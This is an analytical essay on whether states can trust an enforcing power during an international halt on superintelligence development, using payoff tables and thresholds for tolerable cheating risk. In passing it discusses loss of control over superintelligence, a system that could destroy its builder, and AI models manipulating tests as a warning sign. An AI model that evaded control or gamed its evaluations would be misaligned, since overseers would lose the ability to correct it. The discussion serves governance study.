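Roussel and colleagues treat the harm a catastrophe would do as a fact that both states take into account. They acknowledge that the results could change if the states disagreed about that harm or did not know each other's beliefs. This matters for an enforcing power because its leaders' fear of superintelligence, however strong, reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it.

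Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the enforcer's leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and a 30% chance that they put it at 2%. The rival then sees a 30% chance that fear is not enough to stop them from cheating. Speeches would not change that estimate much, because a government planning to cheat could make the same ones. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, complains that Silicon Valley leaders describe doomsday scenarios while racing to build and sell the technology.

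Roussel and colleagues believe that concern about losing control of AI is growing. They cite opinion polls, letters signed by leading researchers, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British AI safety summit in 2023. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns scientists and the public rather than the people who would order a secret project. The behavior of the American and Chinese governments is also hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also think Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened chip export controls.

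Joint safety research might be better evidence than speeches. Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same experiments and briefed both governments, each side would at least know what the other's leaders had heard.

It would also help with a problem that gets worse if a halt achieves its purpose, which is to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. As they make progress, leaders will have less reason to fear AI. If the enforcer's leaders lowered their estimate of the risk from 20% to 5%, the average value of a secret project in the example would rise from −120 to +45. If the breakthrough that persuaded them was secret, their rival would not know that anything had changed.

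The leaders might also be wrong to feel confident. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning one generation of AI could make governments complacent about the next. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides what happens to everyone. A long halt would give many people the opportunity to be that actor. Suppose each American presidential term has an independent 20% chance of producing a president who thinks the risk is below 9%. Over five terms, or twenty years, the chance of at least one such president is about 67%.

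Suspicion of a rival can also lead a state to race when it takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. The leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they race. They would hold back if good inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%.

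Suppose the enforcer's leaders in the earlier example think that abstaining carries a 30% chance of a defeat as bad as catastrophe, and that building superintelligence first would prevent it. Abstaining is then worth −300 instead of zero, and they would accept up to about a 36% risk of catastrophe to build it first. Fear of catastrophe can therefore reliably restrain an enforcing power only if it trusts its rivals.

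### Why the prize is also a danger

Katzke and Futerman also have an argument for leaders who are not especially worried about AI. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as supporters of a race already do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should also be afraid of winning the race.

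Since other countries could keep up with gradual progress, a state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved rapidly, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system that could defeat every other army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the system obeyed orders, the few people giving the orders could overpower the rest of their own government.

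This makes a secret project look less attractive, but it does not show how dangerous the project would be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that competition would increase the danger because developers would hurry and neglect safety. An enforcing state that cheated while everyone else obeyed would have less need to hurry. It might conclude that the halt had removed one of the main dangers of building superintelligence, although secrecy would limit how many experts could check its work.

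If their argument is right, the choice between abstaining and racing is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to abstain as long as the other does. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs, adapted from the numbers in their paper.

| | The other state abstains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
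| This state abstains | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the other state is abstaining, this state does better by abstaining when 10q is greater than 2q + (1 − q), or when q is above 1/9 (about 11%). So it could think the other state was probably cheating and still have good reason to abstain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

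That result depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident in the other's restraint. If it were worth 12, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. A government that expects to control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world would probably choose a number closer to 12.

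### Settling for partial assurance

Patell and Guest also think that a rival may not need complete assurance, because it will be uncertain about the threat. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three is 6%.

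In the earlier commitment game, a rival that would lose 50 by resisting and 500 by being exploited could tolerate up to a 10% chance of exploitation. If it put the chance at 6%, it would wait without asking for anything more. But if advances in AI convinced it that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, its estimate would rise to 30%, even if American intentions had not changed.

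Under a halt, a rival can take less comfort in the hope that an American lead would be temporary, because it has agreed not to catch up in AI.

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a workable pact should assume no trust. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that obeying the rules is the sensible choice. The United States and China would only have to agree on which disasters to avoid and which warning signs should make them slow down, not on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI.

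These signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Wagman thinks this would be more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. But most of the signs would appear first inside laboratories, so a rival would still need the kind of access governments find hardest to grant.

Thorbecke sets a lower goal for talks between the two countries. Each side should learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is addressing them, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for reckless acceleration. Even that may be difficult. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke therefore wants to keep the talks separate from trade disputes.

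### What sets the rival's threshold

How much doubt a rival can tolerate depends on what it would lose if the enforcing state deceived it, what it would lose by resisting, and whether it would discover the cheating in time to respond. Resisting could mean expelling inspectors and restarting its own AI projects, which might bring sanctions or sabotage and end the halt.

Suppose resisting costs the rival R and would protect it from the enforcer's secret lead. If it keeps to the halt and the enforcer is cheating, it loses L if it finds out too late and a smaller amount, E, if it finds out in time. The chance that it finds out in time is d. The highest chance of cheating that the rival should tolerate is then

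R / ((1 − d) × L + d × E)

The table assumes that E is 50.

| Situation | R | L | d | Highest chance of cheating the rival should tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 500 | 0% | 10% |
| Resisting is cheaper | 20 | 500 | 0% | 4% |
| Fear of superintelligence makes ending the halt costlier | 150 | 500 | 0% | 30% |
| Inspections usually give enough warning | 50 | 500 | 80% | 36% |
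| The same inspections, but deception is ten times as costly | 50 | 5,000 | 80% | 5% |

In the earlier search example, clean inspections could not bring the rival's estimate below 12.5%. That would be too high for the rival in the first row but acceptable to the one in the fourth. It would also be too high for the rival in the last row, because that rival fears permanent domination.

Early warning helps only if the rival still has time to respond. Suppose a secret project takes 18 months, and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. A rival that needs 12 months to restart its own programme must learn of the project in the first six months, and the chance of that is about 47%. If it could restart in three months, it would have 15 months to find out, and the chance would rise to about 79%. With the costs in the first row, the faster restart would raise the doubt the rival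 could tolerate from about 17% to 35%.

A rival that kept some of its own chips and experts ready might not need to trust the enforcing power as much. But this would also shorten the rival's breakout time and give the enforcing power more to worry about. If both sides could restart AI development within three months, they might feel safer from each other, but the halt might also be more fragile.

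Some countries have no useful way to resist. A country with few chips and no nuclear weapons might comply even if it were almost certain that the enforcer was cheating, because restarting its own small programme would not protect it. Observers therefore could not tell from its compliance whether it believed the promise.

The enforcing power mainly has to satisfy the countries that could restart frontier AI development, and it may have to satisfy all of them. Suppose three such countries can tolerate a 10%, 20% and 35% chance that the enforcer is cheating, and each thinks the chance is 12%. Only the first leaves, but its departure gives the enforcer a new reason to restart, so the other two might raise their estimates to 25%. The second would then leave as well, and the third might follow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly warns that countries with their own chips may abandon the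 agreement and join the race if they are not sure that anyone can stop a forbidden project.
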